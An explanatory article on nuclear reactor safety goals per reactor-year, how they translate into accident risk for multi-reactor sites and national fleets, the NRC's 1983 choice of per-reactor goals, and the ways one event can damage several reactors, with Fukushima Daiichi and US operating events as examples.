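# Nuclear safety goals per reactor, and the accident risk of whole sites and fleets

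## What does a safety goal per reactor-year measure?

A nuclear safety goal is a numerical target for how rarely a nuclear power plant should have a serious accident, or for how much the plant may add to nearby people's risk of death. The United States began to write such goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and many other countries now have their own. Nearly all the accident goals refer to one reactor operating for one year. But people live near sites that may hold several reactors, and governments are responsible for fleets that may have dozens or hundreds. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in March 2011, three reactors on one site suffered core damage in the same disaster. Working out what a goal for one reactor implies for a site or a fleet requires arithmetic and an estimate of how likely reactors are to fail together.

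A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Ten reactors running for a year make ten reactor-years, and so does one reactor running for ten. A goal of "1 in 10,000 per reactor-year" is a frequency. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a frequency as the average number of occurrences per unit of time. Analysts can use it to calculate the chance of an accident in a stated period, and can combine it with other frequencies and probabilities. A frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year does not mean that the reactor will run safely for 9,999 years and then fail. No reactor will last nearly that long, and Siu and colleagues call the 10,000-year average interval a theoretical concept.

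### From a disturbance to a death

Severe accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency at each reactor by counting them, so analysts use a model called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA; outside the United States usually "probabilistic safety assessment"). F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed the general method in 1967, and the NRC published the first comprehensive assessment of a nuclear plant in 1975. Each accident in the model starts with an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, a fire, an earthquake or the loss of power from the grid. Analysts then map what the plant's equipment and crew might do next as a series of branches and assign a probability to each one.

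Siu and colleagues use 5 in 100 a year as an example frequency for the loss of grid power. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose that the emergency diesel generators all fail to start 1 time in 1,000, and that the crew then fails 1 time in 10 to restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of the whole sequence is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million per reactor-year. Analysts repeat this for thousands of sequences and add up the results to get the core damage frequency (CDF). A PRA that stops there is a Level 1 PRA.

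The NRC uses "core damage" to mean that the fuel has deteriorated so far that the radioactive material it gives off could significantly affect public health if it escaped. This is less severe than a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the first damage to the fuel and the first melting, and about 80 more passed before large amounts of fuel moved. Many PRAs nevertheless treat core damage and meltdown as the same state, because their models aren't detailed enough to account for the crew stopping an accident between the two.

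A damaged core harms nobody outside the plant as long as the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor, holds. A Level 2 PRA therefore also covers the release of radioactive material from the plant. If the containment fails early in 1 of every 10 such accidents, the sequence above contributes 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the large early release frequency (LERF), the frequency of large releases that occur before people nearby can take protective action. A Level 3 PRA also estimates the harm to people, which depends on where the wind takes the material, who leaves in time and what dose the others receive. If an average neighbour has a 1 in 50 chance of dying from such a release, the sequence adds 1 in 100 million to that person's yearly risk of death.

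Each level requires everything below it plus new assumptions, which is one reason Level 3 is the rarest. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty national organisations by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Level 1 and Level 2 assessments are common for operating reactors in the participating countries, and the paper gives the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea as examples of countries where analysts also do Level 3.

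A CDF estimate is also very uncertain, and the single figure people quote is usually the mean of its probability distribution. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose CDF probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 (the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution). The median is 1 in 100,000, but the long upper tail raises the mean to 2.7 in 100,000. US guidance compares the mean with the guideline, so a plant that meets the guideline may still have a true frequency above it.

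The figure also depends on what the analysts included. Early PRAs looked mainly at reactors running at power, until a French study around 1990 found that core damage could be about as frequent during shutdown. For new reactors, France sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 for all failures and hazards except malicious acts, and an objective of 1 in a million for internal events alone. Comparing the objective with another country's all-hazards figure would make French policy look ten times stricter than it is.

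### The American objectives and their stand-ins

The NRC adopted two qualitative safety goals in 1986. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways to generate electricity. The Commission also set two quantitative health objectives to gauge whether plants meet these goals. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person near a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation for the population in the area should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

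Gordon and colleagues give these as 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death within one mile of the plant's boundary and 2 in a million a year for cancer death within ten miles. These figures imply a background risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year for fatal accidents and 2 in 1,000 a year for fatal cancer.

Both objectives limit the risk to an average person, and neither depends on how many people live nearby. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. If nobody lives within a mile of the fence, analysts assume that someone does. The objectives cover only health. The Commission set no goal for contaminated land or lost property. Its staff raised the matter again in 1997 and 2000, but the policy statement has not changed since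 1986.

Directly showing that a plant meets a health objective takes a Level 3 PRA, so the NRC uses two simpler stand-ins: a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the cancer objective, and a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the prompt death objective. A CDF of 1 in 10,000 satisfies the cancer objective if an average person within ten miles has no more than a 1 in 50 chance of dying of cancer after a core damage accident. A LERF of 1 in 100,000 satisfies the prompt death objective if an average person within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death after a large early release. Each of these limits is the health objective divided by the matching accident frequency.

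Neither stand-in appears in the 1986 statement. It proposed instead that the frequency of a "large release" be below 1 in a million per reactor-year, and left the NRC staff to define "large". After several years of trying, the staff concluded in 1993 that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them stop. LERF replaced the large-release guideline a few years later. The staff chose 1 in 100,000 because existing PRAs suggested that this limit would ensure that plants met the objective on prompt death without being unnecessarily strict.

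Missing the guideline has fewer consequences for a plant than the word "goal" may suggest. In 1990 the Commission told its staff not to use quantitative PRA objectives as licensing standards because it considered the results too uncertain. The guidelines matter most when an operator asks to change the terms of its licence. The staff then expect a plant with a CDF above 1 in 10,000 to propose only changes that lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

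### The values in other countries

Gordon and colleagues report that a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year is a common international benchmark, and that 1 in a million is typical for large releases. Many regulators set stricter goals for new plants than for existing ones. China, Hungary, Romania and South Korea all use 1 in 10,000 for core damage at existing plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. For large releases, they use 1 in 100,000 at existing plants and 1 in a million at new ones. Finland uses 1 in 100,000 for core damage at both, as an objective for existing reactors and a binding limit for new ones. The Netherlands sets its limit at 1 in a million for both existing and new reactors. The survey's US entry does not distinguish between existing and new plants. When the American industry proposed 1 in 100,000 for its future designs, the Commission praised the commitment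 but declined to make it a requirement.

These figures are harder to compare than they look. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Elsewhere the number may be a legal limit, a design target or a rough indication. "Large release" means 100 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium-137 in Japan and Finland, whereas Hungary defines it in words. The core damage and release criteria are all expressed per reactor-year, which Gordon and colleagues attribute largely to analysts' practice of studying one reactor at a time. Some criteria for harm to people cover more than a single reactor. The United Kingdom, for example, calculates the risk of death for the site.

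### One number, three answers

An engineer comparing two designs can use a per-reactor frequency directly, because it measures how often a given reactor will fail. It doesn't directly give the figures other people need. Someone who lives next to the site cares about the risk from everything on it, however many reactors it has. A government, or an industry that fears for its reputation, wants to know how often an accident will happen somewhere in the country.

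The others have to accumulate it. Let f be the frequency per reactor-year, n the number of reactors and t the number of years. The average number of accidents over the whole period is then f·n·t. To get the probability of at least one, cut the period into a large number k of short slices. The chance of an accident in any one slice is close to f·n·t/k, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − f·n·t/k) multiplied by itself k times. As the slices shrink, this product approaches exp(−f·n·t). Hence

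P(at least one accident) = 1 − exp(−f·n·t)

The table applies the formula to a deliberately round CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the American guideline. Siu and colleagues found that the median of licensees' estimates for 61 US reactors was about half that.

| | Average interval between accidents | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.4% |
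| A site with 4 reactors | 2,500 years | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| A fleet of 100 reactors | 100 years | 1.0% | 33% |

The individual reactors are identical in every row. An owner can truthfully say that a core damage accident at any one of them is very unlikely, but the country's government should still plan for a one-in-three chance of such an accident anywhere in the country within 40 years.

The risk to the neighbour of the four-reactor site depends on both the frequency of core damage and the chance that an accident harms them. Suppose each reactor just meets the CDF guideline and each accident gives the neighbour a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer, the highest chance the guideline allows for. One reactor then adds 2 in a million a year, which equals the objective, and four add 8 in a million. Whether that breaks the objective depends on whether "plant" means the reactor or the site, and the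 NRC's wording changed from "plant site" to "plant" in 1983. The example is a worst case. In 1990 the Commission noted that the plants in a sample of PRAs had lower risks than the health objectives required, which leaves room for more than one reactor per site. Reactors in the next province add almost nothing to the neighbour's risk, though they count in full towards the national total.

A limit per reactor can also be derived from a goal for a whole fleet. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a US trade body, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across the whole expected fleet. From that goal it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious core damage. The limit matches the goal only for a fleet of roughly the size the Forum expected. If the fleet doubles and the limit per reactor stays the same, accidents happen twice as often.

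The formula assumes that all the reactors are alike and that their accidents are independent. If the reactors differ, one can add up their separate frequencies instead of using f·n. The independence assumption is harder to do without, because a single earthquake or flood can strike every reactor on a site. Suppose that whatever damages one core at the four-reactor site also damages the other three. Accidents there would happen once in 10,000 years on average instead of once in 2,500, and each would damage four cores. The average number of damaged cores per century would stay the same, but each accident the neighbours faced would involve perhaps four times as much radioactive material.

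## Why did the United States set its goals per reactor and not per site?

The NRC originally planned to apply its numerical goals to whole sites. It switched to single reactors in 1983, after some commenters on the draft complained that the goals would be harder to meet at sites with several reactors.

By then, regulators had been expressing accident frequency per reactor-year for about a decade. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that accidents exposing people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested the same limit for accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

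In 1980 the committee drafted trial goals that became the basis for the agency's later policy, according to the NRC's history. The draft used a different basis for each kind of harm. The goal for large-scale fuel melting was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The goals for a person's risk of death applied to the people most exposed, who would presumably live close to the plant. For society as a whole, the committee counted deaths per ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what one large reactor generates in a year. It proposed a goal of fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths for that amount and an upper limit of 10, because pollution from a coal plant with the same output would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. A goal based on electricity output allows the same national total of deaths whether the reactors stand together or apart.

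The Commission published its own draft in February 1982. Its guidelines for individual and societal risk both applied per site, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, a staff summary written after the Fukushima accident. Some commenters objected that this would mean tighter requirements for reactors at multi-unit sites than for those at single-unit sites, and the Commission agreed. In a May 1983 report (NUREG-0880, Revision 1), the NRC explained that the Commission had decided "not to impose a regulatory bias against multiunit sites" and had therefore changed the objectives "from risks per site to risk per plant".

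The NRC later adopted a cancer objective of 2 in a million a year, which is 0.1 percent of the neighbours' background cancer risk. If it applied per site, each reactor at a three-reactor site could add only about 0.7 in a million, a third of what a lone reactor could add. If it applies per reactor, each of the three can add the full 2 in a million, and together they may reach 0.3 percent of the background risk.

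The choice affected most of the American fleet. When the staff wrote their summary, 32 US sites had two operating reactors and three had three, for a total of 73 reactors. Two more were under construction at the Vogtle site in Georgia, which has had four operating reactors since 2024.

### The study that the Commission dropped

The NRC's action plan after Three Mile Island, published in 1980, called for new rules on accidents that damage the core. In the later phase of that work, the staff were to consider how an accident at one reactor would affect the reactor next to it.

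The Commission cancelled this part of the plan. In its instructions on SECY-82-1B, a paper about severe accident policy that the staff summary dates to March 1983, it listed the effects of severe accidents at multi-unit sites among the issues with "minimal value for improved safety" and told the staff not to consider them further. That same month it published its revised goals, which were set per plant.

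According to the staff summary, because the goals applied per reactor, the NRC had no regulatory reason to estimate the total risk of a multi-unit site. Each reactor also has its own licence, which gave analysts another reason to study reactors individually.

In the mid-2000s, Karl Fleming, a consultant who worked on risk assessments for the industry, described the resulting practice in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*. Some multi-unit sites had assessed only one of their reactors and argued that the others were the same. Analysts typically credited a reactor with equipment it could borrow from its neighbour, but almost always ignored the chance that the neighbour would be having an accident at the same time and would need the equipment itself. The standards for risk assessments did not require them to consider accidents at several reactors at once.

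The agency also had little information on harm to the public. In a later staff paper, the NRC acknowledged that it had sponsored no Level 3 assessment since NUREG-1150, its study of severe accident risks at five plants, completed around 1990. The staff instead used the stand-in measures, core damage and early release. Those measures describe a single reactor, and without a Level 3 assessment nobody could calculate the combined risk of several reactors to people living nearby.

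### Plant or site?

The wording of the final policy did not settle whether the goals applied to each reactor or to the whole site. The 1986 objective on prompt death covers an average person "in the vicinity of a nuclear power plant", but the Commission defined the vicinity as the area within one mile of the site boundary. In a passage that Fleming quotes, the staff acknowledged that the policy used both "plant" and "site", and that they could not tell whether the Commission had meant to address the combined risk of the reactors at a site. Fleming noticed that the industry also used "plant" loosely. The titles of the safety reports for Byron, Braidwood, Sequoyah and South Texas refer to a facility with several reactors as one plant.

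The NRC staff could have cleared this up when they proposed revising the policy, but the *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001) kept most of the original text, including "in the vicinity of a nuclear power plant". It also explained that the goal for individuals is meant to let people living or working near nuclear plants go about their daily lives without special concern about being close to them. This purpose favours the site reading, because someone who lives next to three reactors has no reason to care which of them an accident starts in.

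Older NRC rules did cover sites with several reactors, but only where the reactors are connected. General Design Criterion 5 bars reactors from sharing equipment important to safety unless the designer can show that sharing will not significantly impair the equipment's safety functions, including the orderly shutdown and cooling of the other reactors if one has an accident.

The siting rule, 10 CFR 100.11, sets the size of the exclusion area around a reactor, the size of the low population zone beyond it, and the required distance to the nearest population centre. If an accident in one reactor would not start an accident in another, the applicant calculates these distances for each reactor separately. If the reactors are interconnected enough that an accident in one could affect the safety of another, the applicant has to assume that they all release radioactive material at the same time.

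Both rules concern problems that spread from one reactor to another. Two reactors that share nothing can satisfy them even though one earthquake would shake both. A limit for each site would not fully solve this either, because some neighboring plants count as separate sites. The staff summary lists the Hope Creek reactor in New Jersey separately from the two Salem reactors, although they are so close that they face essentially the same external hazards. It does the same with the neighboring FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point plants in New York.

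### Modular reactors reopen the question

By the early 2000s, companies were proposing small reactors, or modules, that an operator would build in groups. The staff expected that up to eight modules might together match the output of one large reactor. Under a per-reactor goal, each module is allowed the same accident risk as the large reactor that the group replaces. If eight modules each just met the core damage guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year, and their accidents were independent, the group would have an accident once in 1,250 years on average, eight times as often as a large reactor that just met the guideline.

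In June 2003 the Commission asked its staff for options. They presented them in the NRC's *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure for New Plant* (2005), also known as SECY-05-0006:

- Option 1 kept the existing practice, so that each module had the full allowance.
- Option 2 divided the core damage goal among the modules. With eight modules, each would have to reach 1 in 80,000. A small core holds less radioactive material than a large one, but the modules got no credit for this.
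- Option 3, which the staff favoured, counted core damage across all the modules regardless of their size, but took size into account when judging how well the design limited the harm.

Fleming, who summarised all three, wrote that it was not clear to him how the staff meant to apply Option 3.

The staff limited their proposal to modules. They argued that the combined risk to neighbours remained small because no site then had more than three licensed reactors and many existing plants were already as safe as the goals required. They thought that adding a few large reactors to an existing site would increase that risk only slightly, and that the question did not need an answer soon.

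The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards disagreed about the scope. In April 2004 it had written that the health objectives apply to the whole site, so the combined risk from all its reactors, existing plants as well as modules, should stay within them. The committee could not agree on a goal for core damage. One of the two views in its letter was that this goal should depend on the number of reactors in the country, not at the site. Applying the health objectives per site and the core damage goal nationwide is consistent if they serve different purposes. The health objectives protect people living near the site, while a limit on core damage also protects public confidence in nuclear power, which an accident anywhere in the country could weaken.

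In July 2005 the staff widened their proposal (SECY-05-0130). The combined risk of all new reactors at a site, modular or not, would have to stay within the health objectives, but the reactors already there would not count. Wallis (2005), the committee's chairman, replied for the committee in *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* that the existing plants might already exceed the objectives on their own. He wrote that the health objectives are criteria for the risk at a site, which depends on the number and size of the reactors, the weather, the population and the emergency plans, so the risk to a neighbour should logically include every unit at the site. A majority of the committee wanted the frequencies of core damage and large releases to become separate measures of how safe a design is, wherever it was built.

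Despite that distinction, the committee remained split over how to treat modules. Some members wanted to apply a core damage goal of 1 in 100,000 a year to the whole eight-module package of the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a gas-cooled design. Each module would then need a frequency of about 1 in 800,000 a year if accidents were independent. These members argued that the modules might interact, so analysing one alone might not be meaningful. Other members wanted each module to meet 1 in 100,000. A designer might be able to make a module too small to produce a large release, and they saw this as a form of protection in itself, provided that the analysis covered failures common to several modules.

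The committee also concluded that the NRC should not approve new reactors at a site where the risk already exceeded the health objectives. Existing sites where nobody planned to build would need no assessment. Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, found it remarkable that their colleagues would tolerate any number of old reactors on a site as long as nobody added a new and safer one. They feared that the rule would block improvements. They also argued that the objectives were an aiming point, not a minimum standard, and that analysts couldn't yet calculate whether a plant met them. Analysts still treated fires, shutdown periods and natural hazards only crudely.

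The Commission rejected the staff's recommendations in a memorandum of 14 September 2005, a week before the committee sent its letter on 21 September, according to the staff's reply, the NRC's *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing* (the letter has the same title). The Commission did not adopt a site goal instead. In January 2006 the staff promised new recommendations on combined risk (NRC, 2007). Three commissioners supported asking the public about a wider rewrite of the reactor rules and two opposed it, according to the vote record on the NRC's *Staff Plan to Make a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision to 10 CFR* (2006). After Fukushima, the staff summary still described the safety goals as applying per reactor.

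### Does the 1983 reason hold?

Fleming objects to the per-reactor basis because people near a site face the total risk from all its reactors, including accidents at a single reactor and accidents that involve several at once. If an operator adds a reactor and nothing else changes, the neighbours' risk goes up, although every reactor may still meet its own goal.

The commenters who objected to the 1982 draft were in effect asking for fairness between owners. Their point was reasonable, because a site limit would require a reactor to be safer if another one stood beside it. It might even require an operator to improve an existing reactor when a second one started up next door. It might also push companies to build on new sites, which would expose more people to some risk. Fleming lists extra equipment and staff among the advantages of a shared site, since they can help when one reactor has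 a problem.

This argument is much stronger for societal risk than for individual risk. If two identical reactors have independent accidents, the expected number of deaths in the country is the same whether they share a site or stand on two sites with similar surroundings. A stricter limit for the shared site would therefore be arbitrary. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal to count deaths per unit of electricity would have avoided this problem.

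A neighbour's own risk, however, does depend on the arrangement, because someone who lives near both reactors faces about twice the risk of someone who lives near one. The 1982 draft had guidelines of both kinds, and the Commission moved both to a per-plant basis for the same reason. That reason is weakest for individual risk, yet both health objectives in the final policy limit the risk to an average person nearby. If the goal is that such a person should bear no significant additional risk, it makes more sense to apply the objectives to the site.

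Per-site goals would also have cost owners less than the phrase "tighter requirements" suggests, because the Commission called the health objectives aiming points and said they did not replace existing regulations. An operator would not automatically have been in breach of its licence if its site's risk was above the objective.

The staff later defended the per-reactor practice by arguing that the difference hardly matters while the risks are low. If each of three reactors adds a tenth of the risk the objective allows, together they add about three tenths. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the estimates for each reactor and on adding them up. Adding works reasonably well for cancer, if the risk rises in proportion to the dose. It works less well for prompt death, because radiation kills quickly only above a high dose, and two simultaneous releases might reach that dose when neither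 would alone.

Fleming's more serious complaint was that the argument relied on assessments which assumed that only one reactor could be damaged at a time, so they could not show that accidents at several reactors at once were too rare to matter. One of the few studies of such accidents covered the two-reactor Seabrook station in New Hampshire. It found that they contributed significantly to the combined risk, even though the reactors shared very little equipment.

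## How can one event damage several reactors at the same site?

Reactors on one site usually take power from the same grid connection and cooling water from the same sea, lake or river. They often have the same design, and they may be close enough for an explosion at one to wreck equipment at another. So even reactors that share very little safety equipment, like the two in the Seabrook study, can fail together. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi involved most of these links.

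### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection. A very large earthquake struck offshore, and the running reactors shut down automatically. Reactors at other plants, including Onagawa, Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini, also shut down automatically, according to *Technical Approach for Safety Assessment of Multi-Unit NPP Sites* (Samaddar, Hibino and Coman, 2014), a paper by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff. Shutting down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and removing that heat normally takes pumps, water and electricity.

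In 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded the site. *Initiating Events for Multi-Reactor Plant Sites* (Muhlheim, Flanagan and Poore, 2014), a review by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that the two events disabled AC power, DC power, fire protection, communications, and the plant's ability to release heat to the sea. Analysts of common-cause failure had mostly looked at groups of similar components, such as several pumps of one model. The flood disabled quite different types of equipment at several reactors at once.

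Units 1 to 4 had no working AC supply. Over the next few days the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling, and all three cores suffered severe damage. The overheated fuel rods reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which escaped into the reactor buildings. Explosions wrecked the buildings of Unit 1 on 12 March, Unit 3 on 14 March and Unit 4 on 15 March. Operators had already moved all the fuel out of Unit 4's reactor, but Muhlheim and colleagues say that hydrogen leaking from Unit 3 through a common venting system probably caused the explosion there.

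Samaddar and colleagues write that the resources for managing a severe accident were sized for one unit, but several reactors and the spent fuel pools (the tanks of water that hold used fuel) all needed them. Radioactive releases limited where people could work. The explosions damaged much of the equipment that crews had set up to vent the containment, as well as the fire engines and hoses they were using to pump water into the cores. Muhlheim and colleagues add that organisations outside the plant interfered with the response, for example by suggesting that operators delay injecting seawater.

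Units 5 and 6 had no core damage. One of Unit 6's emergency diesel generators survived the flood, and operators connected it to Unit 5 as well. Muhlheim and colleagues credit such electrical connections between units with preventing core damage there and at Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant down the coast that the tsunami also hit.

The reactors' accidents could make each other worse even if they started at different times. *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, gives two main lessons. Accidents that overlap in time can strain the systems and emergency resources that the units share, and reactors, fuel pools and dry fuel storage on one site can significantly affect one another.

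### Eight kinds of dependence

The NRC has since carried out its first risk assessment of a whole site, a two-unit plant that its staff call the "reference plant". *Holistic Approach to Multi-Unit Site Risk Assessment* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2017) identifies the plant as Units 1 and 2 of Vogtle, in Georgia. The NRC team looked for eight kinds of dependence between the reactors, adapting schemes from the IAEA and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*). The kinds overlap somewhat, and a single event often involves more than one.

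Analysts begin with shared initiating events, which are those that would force both reactors to shut down, either at once or after conditions at one or both had worsened. At the reference plant, these were losses of grid power, loss of service water (the water that carries heat away from safety equipment), some fires, earthquakes and high winds. The team then looked for other kinds of dependence only in accidents that started with one of these events. Browns Ferry, in Alabama, had a shared initiating event in 2011, when a storm with tornadoes cut all seven of the plant's 500-kilovolt lines and one of its two smaller ones, and all three reactors shut down automatically.

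Reactors at the same site can share physical resources, such as a water source. Those at the reference plant share three: the switchyards where the grid lines arrive, an alternate source of electricity, and the water supplies reserved for accidents that have already caused extensive damage. In 2003, a large school of small fish called alewives overwhelmed the screens at the water intake that served both units of the Cook plant in Michigan. Some screens failed, fish got into the pumps, and the operators shut down both reactors.

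Reactors may also have shared or connected systems. The reference plant has only a few of these, mainly portable pumps, a building for emergency equipment, and several buildings that join the two units. Older plants often had many more. In 1988, a coupling installed poorly during construction failed in the compressed air system at Braidwood, in Illinois. Air pressure fell, closing the valves that fed water to the steam generators of both reactors, and the operators had to shut both down.

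Identical components can fail for the same reason even if no pipe or cable joins them. Single-reactor assessments already allow for such common-cause failures within a unit. At the reference plant, the team identified only one new group of components that could fail together across the two units, consisting of each unit's turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump. Errors in settings or maintenance can also cause shared failures. In 2006, Catawba in South Carolina lost all its grid power, and both reactors shut down, because relays had the wrong settings. Workers should have changed them in 1981, and the records wrongly showed that they had.

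An accident at one reactor can affect another nearby even when the two have no working connection. In 2013, at Arkansas Nuclear One, a temporary lifting frame collapsed while carrying a generator stator that weighed about 529 tons. The falling stator cut Unit 1 off from the grid, and the vibration tripped a relay in Unit 2's switchgear, which shut that reactor down automatically. Debris also cut an electrical link, disabling the backup diesel generator that served both units. In the 1986 Chernobyl accident, burning graphite from Unit 4 set fire to the roof of Unit 3, though the fire did not burn through it.

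People and organisations link reactors too. Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, has one control room for both units. In 1993 Unit 2 shut down after losing one of its power supplies. The supervisor saw the control room lights fail, concluded that the whole plant was losing grid power, and had Unit 1 shut down 25 seconds later. The decision was cautious, but Unit 1 would have kept running safely. The reference plant has separate control rooms that connect, and its two crews have the same training and procedures. Cooper and Kuritzky write that this arrangement could raise or lower the risk, but that analysts generally expect it to help. A flaw in a shared procedure would exist at both units, but it would start an accident at each only if someone carried out the procedure at both at about the same time, which the NRC judged unlikely.

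An accident can also spread between units, as the hydrogen did at Fukushima. So can a much smaller fault. In 1994 an insulator failed on a Unit 1 transformer at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, and the voltage disturbance shut down Unit 2. Muhlheim and colleagues quote a 2014 NRC discussion of a hypothetical case in which a coolant pipe breaks at Unit 1 and the safety systems work perfectly, preventing core damage. The sudden loss of Unit 1's output might still disturb the grid enough to cut off power to the other units, causing an emergency there. An analyst who looked only at accidents that damage Unit 1's core would miss this one.

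The last kind is the correlated effects of a hazard. One earthquake shakes similar walls, tanks and cabinets in both units, so if one breaks, its counterpart in the other unit is more likely to break too. Cooper and Kuritzky acknowledge that the strength of these correlations is unknown for earthquakes and high winds, and their team assumed perfect correlation for many earthquake failures.

Lightning gives a small real test of that assumption, although not for earthquakes. When it hit the Vogtle site in 1995, voltage surges caused 21 of 53 control rods to drop into Unit 1's core and all of the rods to drop into Unit 2's. At Braidwood in 1989 it set off all ten overvoltage protectors on Unit 1 and seven of the ten on Unit 2. Similar equipment responded alike, but not identically. (In both cases the failures shut the reactors down, which is the safe direction.)

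One hazard may cause another, as when the 2007 earthquake near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan led to a fire. Muhlheim and colleagues found that risk assessments usually treated external hazards one at a time.

Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) concluded in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* that the reactors at the reference plant were mostly independent, except for some identical components and the external hazards they share. That plant has separate safety systems and little shared equipment, so it would be risky to apply the finding to an older plant with many shared systems.

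The same kinds of dependence link reactors to fuel pools. Kim and colleagues note that a pool holds far more radioactive material than a core, sometimes at least three times as much. At a pressurised water reactor, the pool also sits in a building much weaker than the containment. For one severe earthquake at the reference plant, Cooper and colleagues estimate that crews would have about 10 hours to put protective measures in place for the pools and about 22 hours for the reactors. Both jobs depend on the same portable pumps, water tanks and operators. The team found no such dependence for the dry fuel storage.

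### Where sharing helps and where it hurts

Connections between units are often beneficial. Muhlheim and colleagues conclude from earlier NRC studies that well-designed connections can substantially reduce the core damage frequency, and the survival of Fukushima Daiichi's Units 5 and 6 supports this. But one unit can support another only with systems that still work and that it doesn't need itself.

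At Byron, in Illinois, each unit had two essential service water pumps, and one pump could provide enough cooling for a shutdown. The risk assessment assumed that a unit could borrow a pump from the other. However, the plant's operating rules allowed the whole system to be out of service at a unit that was shut down. Fleming worried about the other unit having an accident at the same time, but its pumps might also have been unavailable when it was closed for refuelling.

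A connection between reactors can also spread a failure from one to another. In 1993, Unit 2 at LaSalle, also in Illinois, was getting cooling water for its air compressor from Unit 1. When an electrical fault cut Unit 1's power, the cooling water stopped and Unit 2 lost the compressor. Unit 2 was out of service for refuelling, so the loss had little effect.

Experience of this sort led American designers to share less equipment between reactors. Before the NRC wrote its rule on shared equipment, reactors at the same site often shared service water systems and control rooms. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry damaged safety systems at two units, and later sites had separate equipment for each reactor's important systems. NRC guidance still lets units share AC power systems under certain conditions but advises against sharing DC systems.

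Some modular designs instead share more equipment to save money. In PRISM, a sodium-cooled design with nine reactor modules per plant, Muhlheim and colleagues found that the modules share 59 of 74 systems (about 80 percent) in some way. Some of these, such as drinking water and sewage, matter little for safety, but the modules also share DC power and the main control complex.

Extra staff, likewise, can help only if some reactors on the site are unaffected, because otherwise every crew is busy with its own emergency. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended more equipment for accidents at several units, along with changes to staffing, training and the system for estimating radiation doses, according to Kim and colleagues. These changes address the weakness by basing the number of people and pumps on how many reactors might need them.

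### How often events affect several units

Muhlheim and colleagues searched US operating records and found 39 events that affected more than one unit at a site. Thirty-four affected both units at a two-unit site, three affected two units at a three-unit site, and two affected all three units. They give the period as 1988 to 2014 in one place and 1980 to 2014 in another, so the rate is between 1.1 and 1.4 a year. They cite an earlier study that found 12 simultaneous shutdowns of two reactors between 1987 and 1995, or 1.3 a year. Eleven of them involved an electrical disturbance or a loss of grid power.

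None of the 39 events damaged a core, and they vary a lot in seriousness. One, at Beaver Valley in 2002, was only a finding that silt had built up in the water intake. The silt would have mattered only if the Ohio River had fallen to a level it has never reached.

Electrical events also give the best evidence on how often a problem at one reactor spreads to others at the same site. Of 135 losses of grid power between 1986 and 2004, 12 involved more than one reactor at a site, and each of the 12 affected every reactor there. The chance that the other reactors also lose power depends heavily on the cause. It is about 6 percent when a fault inside the plant cuts off one reactor and 82 percent when the wider grid fails. Samaddar and colleagues, using US data, estimate that about 44 percent of all losses of grid power at a two-unit site affect both units, but a single figure like this does not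 show how much the chance varies by cause.

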